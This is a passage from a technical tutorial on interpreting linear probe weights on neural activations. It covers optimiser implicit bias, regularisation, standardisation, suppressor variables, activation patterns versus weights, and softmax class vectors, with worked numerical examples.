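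With the eight points, this happens even without complete separation. The direction (1, −1) gives the points in A scores of 3, 3, 1 and 1, and those in B scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1. No point in A scores below a point in B, although some tie. Logistic regression can put the boundary at the tied score of 1 and keep lowering the loss on the other four points by lengthening w along (1, −1). The direction of w therefore tends to (1, −1), which differs from both the Fisher discriminant (2, −1) and the mean difference (3, 1). The two clusters have the same covariance, but they are not bell-shaped and contain only four points each.

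#### The direction depends on the optimiser

With complete separation, the direction of w can still converge while its length keeps growing. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on the unpenalised logistic loss converges to the direction of the widest-margin SVM. Each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by roughly e^(−y × score). As w grows, this factor shrinks faster for examples far from the boundary than for those nearest it, so eventually only the nearest examples, called the support vectors, matter.

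The weight vector w turns toward this direction extremely slowly. For almost all datasets, the remaining distance falls as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving it takes roughly the square of the number of steps, for example a million instead of a thousand. The training loss falls much faster, as 1/t, so a flat loss curve is poor evidence that the direction of w has stopped changing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly lengthening w while slowly rotating it.

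The validation loss is no better a guide, because as w grows, the remaining mistakes add more to the loss. When Soudry and colleagues trained an image network, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

Other optimisers lead to other directions. Adam, a variant of gradient descent, divides each coordinate's step by a running measure of the size of that coordinate's past gradients. In the two-activation example, the gradient is always proportional to (2, 1), so gradient descent from zero moves along (2, 1). If we ignore a small constant in its formula, Adam takes equal steps in both coordinates and moves along (1, 1).

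| Fitting procedure | Weights, rescaled so that the member of A scores 1 |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no penalty | (0.40, 0.20) |
| L2 penalty shrinking to zero | (0.40, 0.20) |
| L1 penalty shrinking to zero | (0.50, 0.00) |
| Adam, no penalty | (0.33, 0.33) |

The rows with shrinking penalties follow from an earlier result by Rosset and colleagues, which Soudry and colleagues cite. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the fitted direction approaches the one with the widest margin, with the margin defined using the penalty's measure of length. If the penalty stays above zero, the direction generally doesn't maximize the margin. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent may not reach the widest-margin direction for losses that fall off more slowly than the logistic loss.

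The Fisher discriminant has a similar problem. With fewer examples than coordinates, the estimate of Σ has no inverse, so Σ⁻¹Δ doesn't exist. The direction of w_λ still has a limit as λ shrinks to zero, but Sadeghi and Becker show that this limit is the direction of the part of Δ at right angles to all the variation inside the training clusters. Suppose A contains (4, 1) and (2, 1), and B contains (1, 0) and (−1, 0). All the variation within the clusters is along the first coordinate, and Δ = (3, 1). As λ shrinks, the direction tends to (0, 1), which gives all of A one score and all of B another. At λ = τ = 0.5 the weights are (2, 2), and for very large λ they point nearly along (3, 1). The first coordinate has three times the mean difference of the second, but its share of the total weight ranges from almost zero to almost three quarters, depending on λ. The limit depends on the second coordinate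 having no variance within either cluster, which might not hold if the clusters had a third or fourth activation.

#### Measurements on 148 concepts

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observed several of these effects in ResNet-50. They fitted probes for 148 kinds of object, such as dogs, cars and buildings, using 50 images that contained the object and 50 that didn't. Unpenalised logistic regression separated the training images perfectly for all 148, but accuracy on other images averaged only 81%. Because the weights diverge when separation is perfect, they did not interpret the length of w and reported only its direction.

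They also compared optimisers. On activations from before the network's ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, stochastic gradient descent (which uses random subsets of the examples at each step) produced roughly normally distributed weights. On activations from after the ReLU, most weights were at or near zero, with a few large ones. Adam tended to produce distributions with two peaks, possibly because its equal-sized steps push many weights towards similar positive or negative values, as in the two-activation example. The pattern held for most concepts and for the later layers. The shape of a histogram of probe weights may therefore depend as much on the optimiser as on the network.

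The logistic and mean-difference directions were almost identical when probes were trained on only 10 examples, but they had clearly diverged with 50. In the two-activation example, with one activation in each cluster, the widest-margin direction is exactly Δ, which suggests why the two directions are so similar when there is little data. Agreement between two estimators on a very small dataset is therefore weak evidence that they have found the right direction.

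Restricting the weights can also improve a probe. ResNet-50's activations have a separate entry for each feature at each position in the image. In a comparison using 50 examples per class, giving each feature the same weight at every position raised the logistic probe's accuracy from 82.9% to 84.8%, although it left far fewer weights to fit.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues left out penalties because adding one amounts to assuming a distribution for the weights. An L2 penalty corresponds to a normal distribution, and an L1 penalty to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Nobody knows which distribution is right for concept directions. The fit still isn't neutral without a penalty, because which separating direction it produces then depends on the optimiser and the stopping point.

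### Sign, intercept and length

Swapping the cluster labels reverses every sign in w, b and Δ, so readers can't interpret a positive weight without knowing which cluster is positive. Bajwa and Poesio point their directions from the absence of a behaviour to its presence, so a higher score on the deception direction, for example, means more deception.

The intercept b is needed for classification, but it doesn't affect the AUROC, so a researcher who needs only the direction or the AUROC can leave it out. The mean difference doesn't include an intercept. A common choice is to put the boundary halfway between the two average scores, as the k-means rule does, which gives b = −9 for the eight points with their original labels. A threshold chosen for one estimator doesn't apply to another, since a score of zero is the boundary for a logistic probe with its intercept but has no special meaning for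 the raw projection Δ·h.

Fitting an intercept b along with the weights is different from adding it afterwards, and how b is fitted can change w. Some implementations append a constant coordinate of 1 to every activation and treat b as one more weight. Soudry and colleagues point out that gradient descent then tends to the solution that minimises |w|² + b², which isn't the ordinary SVM solution. For example, adding (3, 1) to both activations in the small example gives (5, 2) in A and (1, 0) in B. The ordinary SVM still has weights (0.4, 0.2), but minimising |w|² + b² gives about (0.17, 0.67), even though the difference between the activations hasn't changed. Subtracting the overall mean from the activations before fitting avoids the problem here.

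A common way to set the length of w is to divide both w and b by |w|. This keeps the boundary where it was and turns the score into the signed distance from it. In the eight-point example, w = (2, −1) and b = −3.5 become (0.89, −0.45) and −1.57, and the score of (6, 3) changes from 5.5 to 2.46. A rescaled logistic score no longer converts directly into a probability, but if the clusters are perfectly separable and the fit has no penalty, that probability already depended on when the fitting stopped.

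Steering uses a different convention, because adding a longer vector changes the activations more. Bajwa and Poesio rescale each direction so that adding it once moves one cluster's mean score to the other's. This means multiplying w by (w·Δ)/|w|².

### Raw and standardised coordinates

Many researchers standardise the activations before fitting. They subtract the training mean μⱼ from each coordinate and divide by its training standard deviation sⱼ. The probe's weights then refer to the standardised coordinates. Gao, Zhu and colleagues give the exact conversion back to the original ones:

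raw weightⱼ = standardised weightⱼ / sⱼ

raw intercept = standardised intercept − sum of (raw weightⱼ × μⱼ)

Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the standardised weights are 1.0 and 0.5.

| Coordinate | Standard deviation | Standardised weight | Raw weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

The same probe has a first weight twice as large as the second in standardised units, but a second weight 50 times as large as the first in raw units. Raising both coordinates from their means by one standard deviation adds 1.5 to the score in either case, calculated as 1.0 + 0.5 in standardised units and 0.1 × 10 + 5 × 0.1 in raw units. A standardised weight gives the change in the score for a one-standard-deviation change in a coordinate, while a raw weight gives the change per unit of activation. Standardised weights are therefore the sensible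 choice for ranking coordinates by how much they affect the score in practice. Raw weights are needed to apply the probe to unprocessed activations or to compare its direction with other directions in the model.

It is easy to mix the two by mistake. The cosine between (1.0, 0.5) and (0.1, 5) is only 0.47, so someone who forgot the conversion could mistake one probe for two different ones. When Gao, Zhu and colleagues measured how much directions change between training samples, they stated that they kept one method's directions in standardised coordinates and the others' in raw ones. Their figures for that method and the others are therefore not strictly comparable.

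The division by sⱼ applies only to weights. A displacement, such as the difference between two activations, is multiplied by sⱼ instead. If (1.0, 0.5) were a displacement in standardised coordinates, the raw displacement would be (10, 0.05). The mean difference can serve as weights or as a displacement, so a file that contains a standardised Δ is ambiguous unless it is labelled as a vector for scoring activations or for moving them. Sadeghi and Becker make the same distinction when they carry directions from one model to another. They convert displacements with the map from the first model to the second, and probe weights with the transpose of the map from the second model to the first.

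If the probe is fitted with a penalty on its weights, standardising the activations first can change its direction, even after the weights are converted back. On raw activations, a coordinate with a small standard deviation needs a large weight to affect the score, and the penalty discourages large weights. Standardising removes this disadvantage. Without a penalty, the Fisher discriminant is the same after conversion with or without standardising.

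The effect can be large at the mean-difference end of the family. Across all eight points, the two coordinates have variances of 4.25 and 1.25, and the raw mean difference Δ is (3, 1). Standardising the coordinates, taking the mean difference and converting it to raw probe weights gives (3/4.25, 1/1.25), or about (0.71, 0.80). The second coordinate now has the larger weight, and the AUROC falls from 15/16 to 13/16. Standardisation could raise the AUROC in another example, for instance when a noisy coordinate with a huge variance dominates Δ.

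### What to state when reporting probe weights

A reader needs the following to interpret or reproduce a weight vector:

- which cluster is positive, and how many independent examples each contains
- the estimator, including the loss function
- the type and strength of the penalty, with the scale of λ (summed or averaged loss, or multiples of τ)
- the optimiser and stopping rule, if the fit has no penalty or a very weak one
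- whether the probe separated the training data perfectly, along with its score on held-out data
- whether the fit included an intercept, whether the penalty applied to it, and its value if the probe is for classification
- whether the weights refer to raw or standardised coordinates, with the means and standard deviations needed for conversion
- whether w has its original length, unit length or some other scale

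## Why a large weight need not mark a difference between the clusters

A linear probe puts weight on any coordinate that helps it separate the clusters. A coordinate can help because its average differs between them. It can also help without differing between them if it shares noise with a coordinate that does differ, because the probe can use it to cancel that noise. Statisticians call such a coordinate a *suppressor*.

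### Cancelling noise with a channel that doesn't differ

Haufe and colleagues work with brain recordings, where each entry of h is a channel, such as an electrode on the scalp. Suppose channel 1 records a signal of interest s plus the heartbeat d, so h₁ = s + d, while channel 2 records only the heartbeat, so h₂ = d. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, since h₁ − h₂ = s. The weights are equal in size, although channel 2 contains none of the signal. We can infer from two nonzero weights only that at least one of the channels contains the signal.

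In their main example, channel 2 can cancel only part of the noise. The mean is (1.5, 0) in cluster A and (−1.5, 0) in cluster B, so Δ = (3, 0) and the clusters don't differ in channel 2. Both clusters are bell-shaped and have the same covariance (each inner bracket is a row):

Σ = [[1.02, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]]

The best linear classifier for such clusters is the Fisher discriminant, w = Σ⁻¹Δ. To invert a two-by-two matrix, we swap the diagonal entries, reverse the signs of the other two and divide by the determinant, which here is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063. This gives

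w = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / 0.063 ≈ (7.1, 14.3)

which is proportional to (1, 2). Channel 2 gets twice the weight of channel 1.

To see why, consider the score h₁ + k·h₂ for different values of k. The gap between the two clusters' average scores is 3 whatever k is, because channel 2 has the same average in both. But k does affect how much the scores vary inside each cluster:

variance = 1.02 − 0.60k + 0.15k²

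This falls from 1.02 at k = 0 to 0.42 at k = 2, then rises again. Haufe and colleagues report how strongly each score correlates with the cluster label in a sample from this distribution. The other columns follow from the means and covariance.

| Score | Gap between averages | Standard deviation within clusters | Correlation with label | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 1.01 | 0.83 | 6.9% |
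| h₂ | 0 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 50% |
| h₁ + 2h₂ | 3 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 1.0% |

The true correlation for h₂ is zero, and 0.04 is sampling noise.

A single activation illustrates the cancellation. Suppose an activation in A has noise of −2 in channel 1, so that h₁ = −0.5. Channel 1 alone would put it in B. But the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so when channel 1 is this low, channel 2 averages about 0.59. The combined score is then −0.5 + 2 × 0.59 = 0.68, which correctly places the activation in A.

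Conversely, a coordinate that does differ between the clusters can have a weight of zero or the wrong sign. In the eight-point example from the first section, A has the higher average on the second coordinate, but the Fisher weight there is negative. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also mention that when two coordinates are about equally informative, the fitting procedure may select one and give the other little or no weight.

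The same thing can happen with any concept vector c in the residual stream, whether or not the individual coordinates have meanings of their own. The clusters can have the same average along c, so that c·Δ = 0, while w·c is large. For example, suppose activations along the direction that separates true from false statements also vary with topic. A truthfulness probe may then put a large weight on a topic direction to cancel that variation, even if the true and false statements cover the same topics. Someone who explained the difference between the clusters by listing the concepts closest to w would wrongly include topic.

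### From weights to an activation pattern

The weights turn an activation into a score. Haufe and colleagues propose to model the opposite direction, from the score s back to the activation:

h = a·s + ε

Here h and s have their averages subtracted, and ε is whatever part of the activation the score doesn't account for. We choose a so that ε is uncorrelated with s. Taking the covariance of both sides with s gives

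Cov(h, s) = a × Var(s)

Since s = w·h, the left side equals Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance of all the activations with both clusters combined. Therefore

a = Σₓw / Var(s)

Each entry of a is the slope we would get by regressing that coordinate on the score.

Their theorem covers several scores at once. If the columns of W are the weight vectors of several probes and Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of their scores, then

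A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

and the columns of A are the patterns. The theorem requires that no score is a weighted sum of the others and that the remainder ε is uncorrelated with all of them. Under these conditions, exactly one such A exists. With a single score, dividing by its variance only changes the length of the pattern, so a ∝ Σₓw.

We can check this on the two-channel example. With clusters of equal size, the combined covariance is Σ + ¼ΔΔᵀ, which adds 2.25 to the variance of channel 1:

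Σₓ = [[3.27, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]]

Σₓw = (3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (2.67, 0)

The variance of the score is 1 × 2.67 + 2 × 0 = 2.67, so the pattern is a = (1, 0). Its entry for channel 2 is correctly zero.

For the Fisher discriminant, this always works. If p is the share of activations in A, then

Σₓw = Σw + p(1 − p)(Δ·w)Δ = [1 + p(1 − p)(Δ·w)]Δ

because Σw = Δ. The pattern therefore lies exactly along the mean difference, and computing it from the weights adds nothing to subtracting one cluster mean from the other. Haufe and colleagues point this out themselves. The equality is no longer exact for regularised probes or for other losses, such as the logistic loss.

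The theorem doesn't guarantee that the pattern belongs to a real concept, because an a that leaves ε uncorrelated with the score exists for any weight vector, including a useless one. If a probe's score contains leftover noise, the coordinates that carry this noise will also appear in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues therefore suggest checking the score's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern.

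A probe with more coordinates than training examples can reproduce the training labels exactly, as the last section showed. Its scores then equal the labels, so the pattern computed on the training data is proportional to Δ whatever the weights are. In that section's example with one activation in each cluster, four different weight vectors fit perfectly, and all four give the pattern (2, 1), up to length. Agreement between the pattern and Δ on the training data is therefore no evidence that the probe is good. Computing the pattern on held-out activations is a better check, because the four probes would generally give different scores there.

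### Regularisation does not solve the problem

A penalty on large weights should discourage the probe from using channels that only cancel noise. In the two-channel example, the regularised weights (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ are proportional to (0.15 + λ, 0.30).

| λ | Weight on channel 2 relative to channel 1 | Correlation of score with label | Pattern entry for channel 2 relative to channel 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
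| 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.90 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.85 | −0.08 |
| very large | 0 | 0.83 | −0.09 |

The weight on channel 2 does shrink, but a small weight after regularisation doesn't show that a coordinate is the same in both clusters. For the eight points, λ = 1 gives the second coordinate a weight of exactly zero, even though the clusters differ on it.

The last column of the table shows that converting the weights to a pattern can also mislead when the probe is strongly regularised. As λ grows, the probe cancels less of the noise, so more of it remains in the score. Channel 2 is correlated with that noise, so it gets a nonzero entry in the pattern. When λ is very large, w points along Δ and the pattern points along ΣₓΔ, which is the mean difference distorted towards directions of high variance. For such a probe, computing Δ directly is better than converting the weights.

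Haufe and colleagues make a similar argument about L1 penalties, which set many weights to zero. A probe may need many nonzero weights to extract a signal in a single channel from the noise, but may need only a few to extract a signal present in many channels. Someone who believes that the clusters differ in only a few coordinates should instead penalize the pattern a. Haufe and colleagues do this by regressing the activations on the score with an L1 penalty on the entries of a.

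### Units, and when weights and patterns agree

If we change a coordinate's units so that its values become 10 times larger, its pattern entry also grows tenfold, because patterns are displacements, but its weight shrinks to a tenth.

For the eight points, the weights are w = (2, −1) and the pattern is a = (0.6, 0.2). Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 changes the weights to (2, −0.1) and the pattern to (0.6, 2). The second coordinate now looks almost irrelevant from its weight, but it has the larger entry in the pattern. Ranking coordinates by size therefore depends on the units, whether the ranking uses weights or patterns, while the signs and zeros stay the same in any units.

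Dividing each pattern entry by the standard deviation of its coordinate removes the units and gives, up to a common factor, the coordinate's correlation with the score. A correlation is also easy to misread, however, because if two coordinates contain the same amount of signal, the noisier one has the lower correlation. By contrast, in recordings that Haufe and colleagues describe, a large artefact that is very slightly correlated with the task can dominate the covariances, although a weak brain signal tracks the task much more closely. Because each measure can mislead, it is useful to look at both correlations and covariances.

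The weights and the pattern point in the same direction exactly when multiplying w by Σₓ changes only its length. This is true for every w if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances. If they are uncorrelated but have different variances, each pattern entry is the coordinate's weight times its variance. The weights and the pattern then have the same signs and the same zero entries, and standardising the coordinates makes the two vectors proportional.

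Standardising doesn't remove suppressors when the coordinates are correlated. In the two-channel example, the standardised weights are 1 × 1.81 = 1.81 for channel 1 and 2 × 0.39 = 0.77 for channel 2. Channel 2 no longer has the larger weight, so the original two-to-one ratio was partly due to the units. But its weight is still far from zero, even though its pattern entry is zero in any units.

### How far apart they are in practice

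#### Simulated and real brain recordings

Haufe and colleagues extended their example to 64 channels in an eight-by-eight grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners with opposite signs, and a distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. The simulated recordings were 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% other noise. They fitted logistic regression with and without penalties to each of 100 datasets of 1,000 observations and compared the results with the true signal pattern.

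| Estimate | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Patterns computed from the weights | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The penalties helped, but even the penalised probes put large weights on the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor. These weights were stable from one dataset to the next and would have been significantly different from zero in a statistical test. Repeating the experiment or testing for significance therefore doesn't reveal a suppressor, because the probe benefits from it every time.

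The simulation favours patterns, because Haufe and colleagues generated its data from the same kind of model that the theorem uses and had many more observations than channels. The correct answer isn't known for real recordings, but results can be partly checked because electrical activity from one place in the brain spreads over the scalp in a predictable way. Haufe and colleagues extracted five components of the alpha rhythm, a strong oscillation, from a recording of a person resting with closed eyes. A single source in the brain could reproduce each component's pattern with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98, but its weights with a correlation of 0.27 to 0.56 at best. For all five components, the largest weights were over the centre of the head, even when the component came from the back.

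Suppressors also cause errors in more elaborate explanation methods. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) created a benchmark in which they knew which features were associated with the label and which were only suppressors. They tested popular methods for ranking features by importance, including LIME and SHAP. Most of these methods could not distinguish the two kinds of feature, so applying one to a probe does not reliably avoid the problem.

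#### 150 probes on language models

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve questions from 25 reasoning tasks step by step. They then took the activation at each token of this reasoning and inserted it into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. Cluster A contains the activations that made the model answer correctly in the second run, and cluster B contains the rest.

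For each task, they fitted logistic probes with an L2 penalty at three late layers of each model, 150 probes in total. They standardised the activations, balanced the clusters and chose the penalty by cross-validation, keeping all activations from the same question in the same fold. At the layers they focused on, the average AUROC on held-out questions was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. They then converted the weights back to raw units and compared them with the pattern and the mean difference.

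| Median cosine similarity | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Weights, least similar two of five fits | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pattern, least similar two of five fits | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mean difference, least similar two of five fits | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The weights are typically more than 70 degrees away from the direction in which the clusters differ. The two always have some positive similarity, because w·a equals 1 when the pattern a is scaled as in the theorem. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that the weights are unsuitable for finding how the clusters differ, and they build their own directions from cluster means.

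The comparison supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to suppressors. Raw activations have a few coordinates with very high variance, and unequal variances alone can make w and a point in different directions. For two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, the weights (1, 1) give the pattern (100, 1). The cosine between the two vectors is 0.71, although neither coordinate cancels any noise. A comparison in standardised coordinates would remove this effect.

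Mehrafarin and Konstas fitted each probe five times and left out a different fifth of the questions each time, so any two fits share three quarters of their training questions. Weights fitted on separate questions would probably agree less closely than the reported 0.82 or 0.84. The pattern can look stable merely because multiplying by the covariance matrix magnifies high-variance coordinates. With the same variances of 100 and 1, the weights (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine of −0.6, but their patterns (100, 2) and (100, −2) have a cosine of 0.999. The stability of the mean difference is more convincing because calculating it doesn't involve that multiplication, though a few coordinates with large values could dominate it too.

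### Between the weights and the mean difference

So far the choice has been between two directions, but there is a continuous range of directions between them. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe it using continuum regression, a statistical method from 1990. For a direction v of unit length, let R²(v) be the squared correlation between v·h and the cluster label, and let V(v) be the variance of the activations along v. The method looks for the direction that maximises

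R²(v) × V(v)^γ

At γ = 0, only the correlation counts, and the result is the Fisher discriminant. At γ = 1, the result is the mean difference, because for clusters of equal size R²(v) × V(v) equals (v·Δ)²/4, which is largest when v points along Δ. As γ grows further, the result approaches the direction in which the activations vary most, even if that direction is unrelated to the clusters. The regularised family also runs from the Fisher discriminant to the mean difference but ends there.

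In the two-channel example, the probe's direction w, the Fisher discriminant, tracks the label more closely than Δ does, but the activations vary much less along it. R² is 0.84 along w and 0.69 along Δ, while the variance is 0.53 along w and 3.27 along Δ.

Fel and colleagues tested the range on Waterbirds, which consists of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In their version, all the landbirds in the training set are on land and all the waterbirds are on water, so a classifier can fit the labels using either the bird or the background. They estimated a background direction for different values of γ and trained classifiers on the activations of DINOv2, an image model, with a penalty for relying on that direction. If the direction captures the background accurately, the classifier should have to use the bird. They measured this with worst-group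 accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

The Fisher discriminant did worst, with worst-group accuracies of about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a non-linear one. An ordinary logistic probe did better. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, stayed level between 1 and 2, and then fell. Fel and colleagues' explanation is that the Fisher discriminant relies on directions with little variance, so penalizing it still lets the classifier use the background through directions with more variance.

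This experiment shows that the direction that best detects a concept can be a poor guide to where a classifier would otherwise pick up that concept. But it tests which direction works best for discouraging a classifier from using a concept, and that direction may not be the best one for naming a difference between clusters. The flat stretch between 1 and 2 also means that the experiment doesn't single out the mean difference.

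### What the weights get right

The weights describe the probe exactly. If an activation changes by δ, the score changes by w·δ, whether or not the clusters differ in that direction. Anyone who wants to know what could fool a deployed detector needs the weights.

The two-channel probe relies on the noise in its two channels being correlated. Suppose that correlation disappears in deployment and nothing else changes. The variance of the score h₁ + 2h₂ inside each cluster rises from 0.42 to 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 = 1.62, and the error rate rises from 1% to about 12%. Using channel 1 alone would still give an error rate of 6.9%. We can see the probe's dependence on the correlation from the weight of 2 on channel 2, but not from the pattern (1, 0), which leaves channel 2 out.

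A suppressor does carry information about the clusters, but only in combination with another channel. Suppose h₁ = 0, halfway between the two means. If the activation belongs to A, its noise in channel 1 must be −1.5, and channel 2 will average about 0.44. If it belongs to B, channel 2 will average about −0.44. So once we know h₁, h₂ helps to identify the cluster. Channel 2 is therefore part of "what differs" if we consider the two channels together, but not if we consider each one separately. Most people who read a list of concepts would assume that the clusters differ on each one separately, and the weights are not the right evidence for that claim.

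Suppressors may receive large weights less often than Haufe's examples suggest. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience: nonsense?*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) added artificial signals to real recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, and varied the signal's strength and the number of channels containing it. Not every setting produced false positives (weight on channels without the signal), and when there were some, those channels were unlikely to have high weights in most cases.

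The result depends on how the noise in those recordings is correlated, so it may not hold for language models. If the noise in activations were correlated in a similar way, we would expect weights and patterns to be fairly similar, at least after correcting for unequal variances. The cosines that Mehrafarin and Konstas measured are low, at 0.30 and 0.23, but they don't include that correction.

### What the pattern gets wrong

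Because the pattern includes everything that varies with the score, it also includes confounds. In an earlier example, deceptive texts were longer on average than honest ones. The first coordinate stood for deception and the second for length, and the activations were (2, 3) and (2, 5) in one cluster and (0, 1) and (0, 3) in the other. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the regularised probe's direction approaches (1, 0), which uses only the deception coordinate. But its pattern is (1, 1), so length and deception contribute equally to it.

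Here only the weights pick out the concept the researcher had in mind. The pattern correctly describes how these two clusters differ, since the deceptive texts really are longer, but it doesn't describe what deception looks like in general. Haufe and colleagues note that patterns will also highlight other brain processes that occur together with the one under study, and that data analysis can't determine whether the link is natural or a result of poor experimental design.

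If we can measure the confound, the version of the theorem for several scores can help. If we use the deception and length coordinates as two scores, W is the identity matrix, Σ_ŝ equals Σₓ, and A = ΣₓΣₓ⁻¹ is also the identity. The pattern for deception is now (1, 0) and the one for length is (0, 1). As in a multiple regression, each pattern describes what changes with one score while the other stays fixed. This requires some variation in length that deception doesn't explain, because Σ_ŝ has no inverse if the two scores are perfectly correlated. The patterns also depend on which scores we include. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the same warning about linear models that predict brain activity from features of a stimulus, where the weight of a feature depends on which other features are in the model.

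Real clusters have confounds that are harder to notice. In the clusters that Mehrafarin and Konstas compared, activations from early in the reasoning are more likely to produce a correct answer than later ones, so the mean difference will include some of what distinguishes early tokens from late ones. They tested how much of the separation position could explain by shuffling the labels among activations at the same position and fitting new probes. These probes could learn only how often activations at each position lead to a correct answer, and their average AUROC was about 0.55 for LLaMA and 0.53 for Qwen. Position therefore explains little of the separation. The test doesn't show how much position contributes to the mean difference, though, because a property can shift the average without helping much with classification.

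The mean difference and the pattern also miss any difference that leaves the averages unchanged. If one cluster has the values −2 and 2 on some coordinate and the other has −1 and 1, squaring the coordinate separates the clusters perfectly, but Δ is zero there. The Fisher discriminant gives that coordinate a nonzero weight only if doing so cancels noise in other coordinates, so its weights don't reveal the difference either.

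For example, while training DINOv2 on Waterbirds, Fel and colleagues used a procedure called LEACE at one layer to remove the difference in mean activation between images with land and water backgrounds. A linear probe refitted at that layer detected the background with an AUROC of 0.59, while a non-linear probe stayed above 0.98. The two groups of activations had the same average but varied around it in different directions. Within the next two layers, linear probes could detect the background again, because the network had converted the difference in spread back into a difference in means.

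## Comparing weights fitted in two different groups

The probes so far had a single weight vector, which separated A from B. Other comparisons involve two vectors. Some classifiers have one vector for each class, and comparing two classes requires subtracting one from the other. Researchers also fit a probe for the same property, such as truthfulness, once in each of two groups. Treating the difference between those two vectors as the difference between the groups is often misleading.

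### One weight vector per class

A classifier for several clusters usually gives each cluster its own weight vector and constant. The University of Edinburgh's *Softmax regression*, a set of course notes, describes the standard way to turn the resulting scores into probabilities. With the constants included, it is

P(A) = e^(w_A·h + b_A) / (e^(w_A·h + b_A) + e^(w_B·h + b_B) + …)

Adding the same vector v to every class's weights multiplies every term in this fraction by e^(v·h), which cancels. The predictions stay the same, so the data can't determine w_A or w_B on its own. They do determine the difference. Dividing P(A) by P(B) and taking the logarithm gives

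log(P(A)/P(B)) = (w_A − w_B)·h + b_A − b_B

The dot product of w_A − w_B with an activation gives the log-odds of A against B, up to a constant. With only two classes, w_A − w_B is the weight vector of ordinary logistic regression.

These three sets of weights make identical predictions for three classes:

| | Original | After adding (−3, −1) | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_A | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (1.67, 0) |
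| w_B | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (−0.33, 1) |
| w_C | (0, 0) | (−3, −1) | (−1.33, −1) |
| w_A − w_B | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Cosine of w_A and w_B | 0.71 | undefined | −0.32 |

In the original weights, w_A has a positive entry for the second coordinate, but raising that coordinate makes A less likely relative to B because w_B has a larger entry there. The cosine between two class vectors is also arbitrary, since it can change from 0.71 to −0.32 without changing the predictions.

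An L2 penalty removes the ambiguity. Of all the shifts, subtracting the average gives the smallest sum of squared weights, so a penalised classifier ends up with the convention in the last column. With two classes, this always gives w_A = −w_B, so their cosine is −1 whatever the data. *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach* describes another convention, which subtracts the weights of one reference class from those of all the others.

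Without a penalty, the part shared by all the class vectors depends on where the fit started. For each example, the gradient for class k is (y_k − P_k)h, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The y's and the P's each add up to 1 over the classes, so the gradients add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the class vectors, and if the starting weights were random, the shared part is still random at the end.

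In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve and fitted a classifier to identify the curve's mean from the activations, with one class for each of nine means between 300 and 700. They used differences between class vectors as steering directions, which avoids the problem because a shift shared by all the class vectors cancels out.

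They also considered separate *one-against-the-rest* probes, which are ordinary two-cluster probes that each separate one class from all the others combined, and found them worse at picking out a class. One possible reason is that the classes were ordered. Suppose three equally large clusters lie on a line, with A centred at 0, B at 2 and C at −2, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1. A softmax classifier has weights of 0, 2 and −2, and its constants assign the middle of the line to A. A linear probe for A against the rest has a weight of zero, because B and C lie symmetrically on either side, so it can't distinguish A from the rest. Dropping C from the data changes that probe's weight to −2, while the softmax difference w_A − w_B is −2 with or without C. A one-against-the-rest weight therefore describes A relative to whatever else was in the dataset, and subtracting two such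 weights doesn't generally give the log-odds of A against B.

### The same property in two groups

From here on, A and B each contain both positive and negative examples of some property. For example, A might contain true and false statements in English, and B true and false statements in French. The vector w_A now comes from a probe fitted only on A, and w_B from one fitted only on B.

The difference between them is the same thing as an *interaction term* in a joint regression. Let G be 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B, and fit

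score = b + w·h + G(c + d·h)

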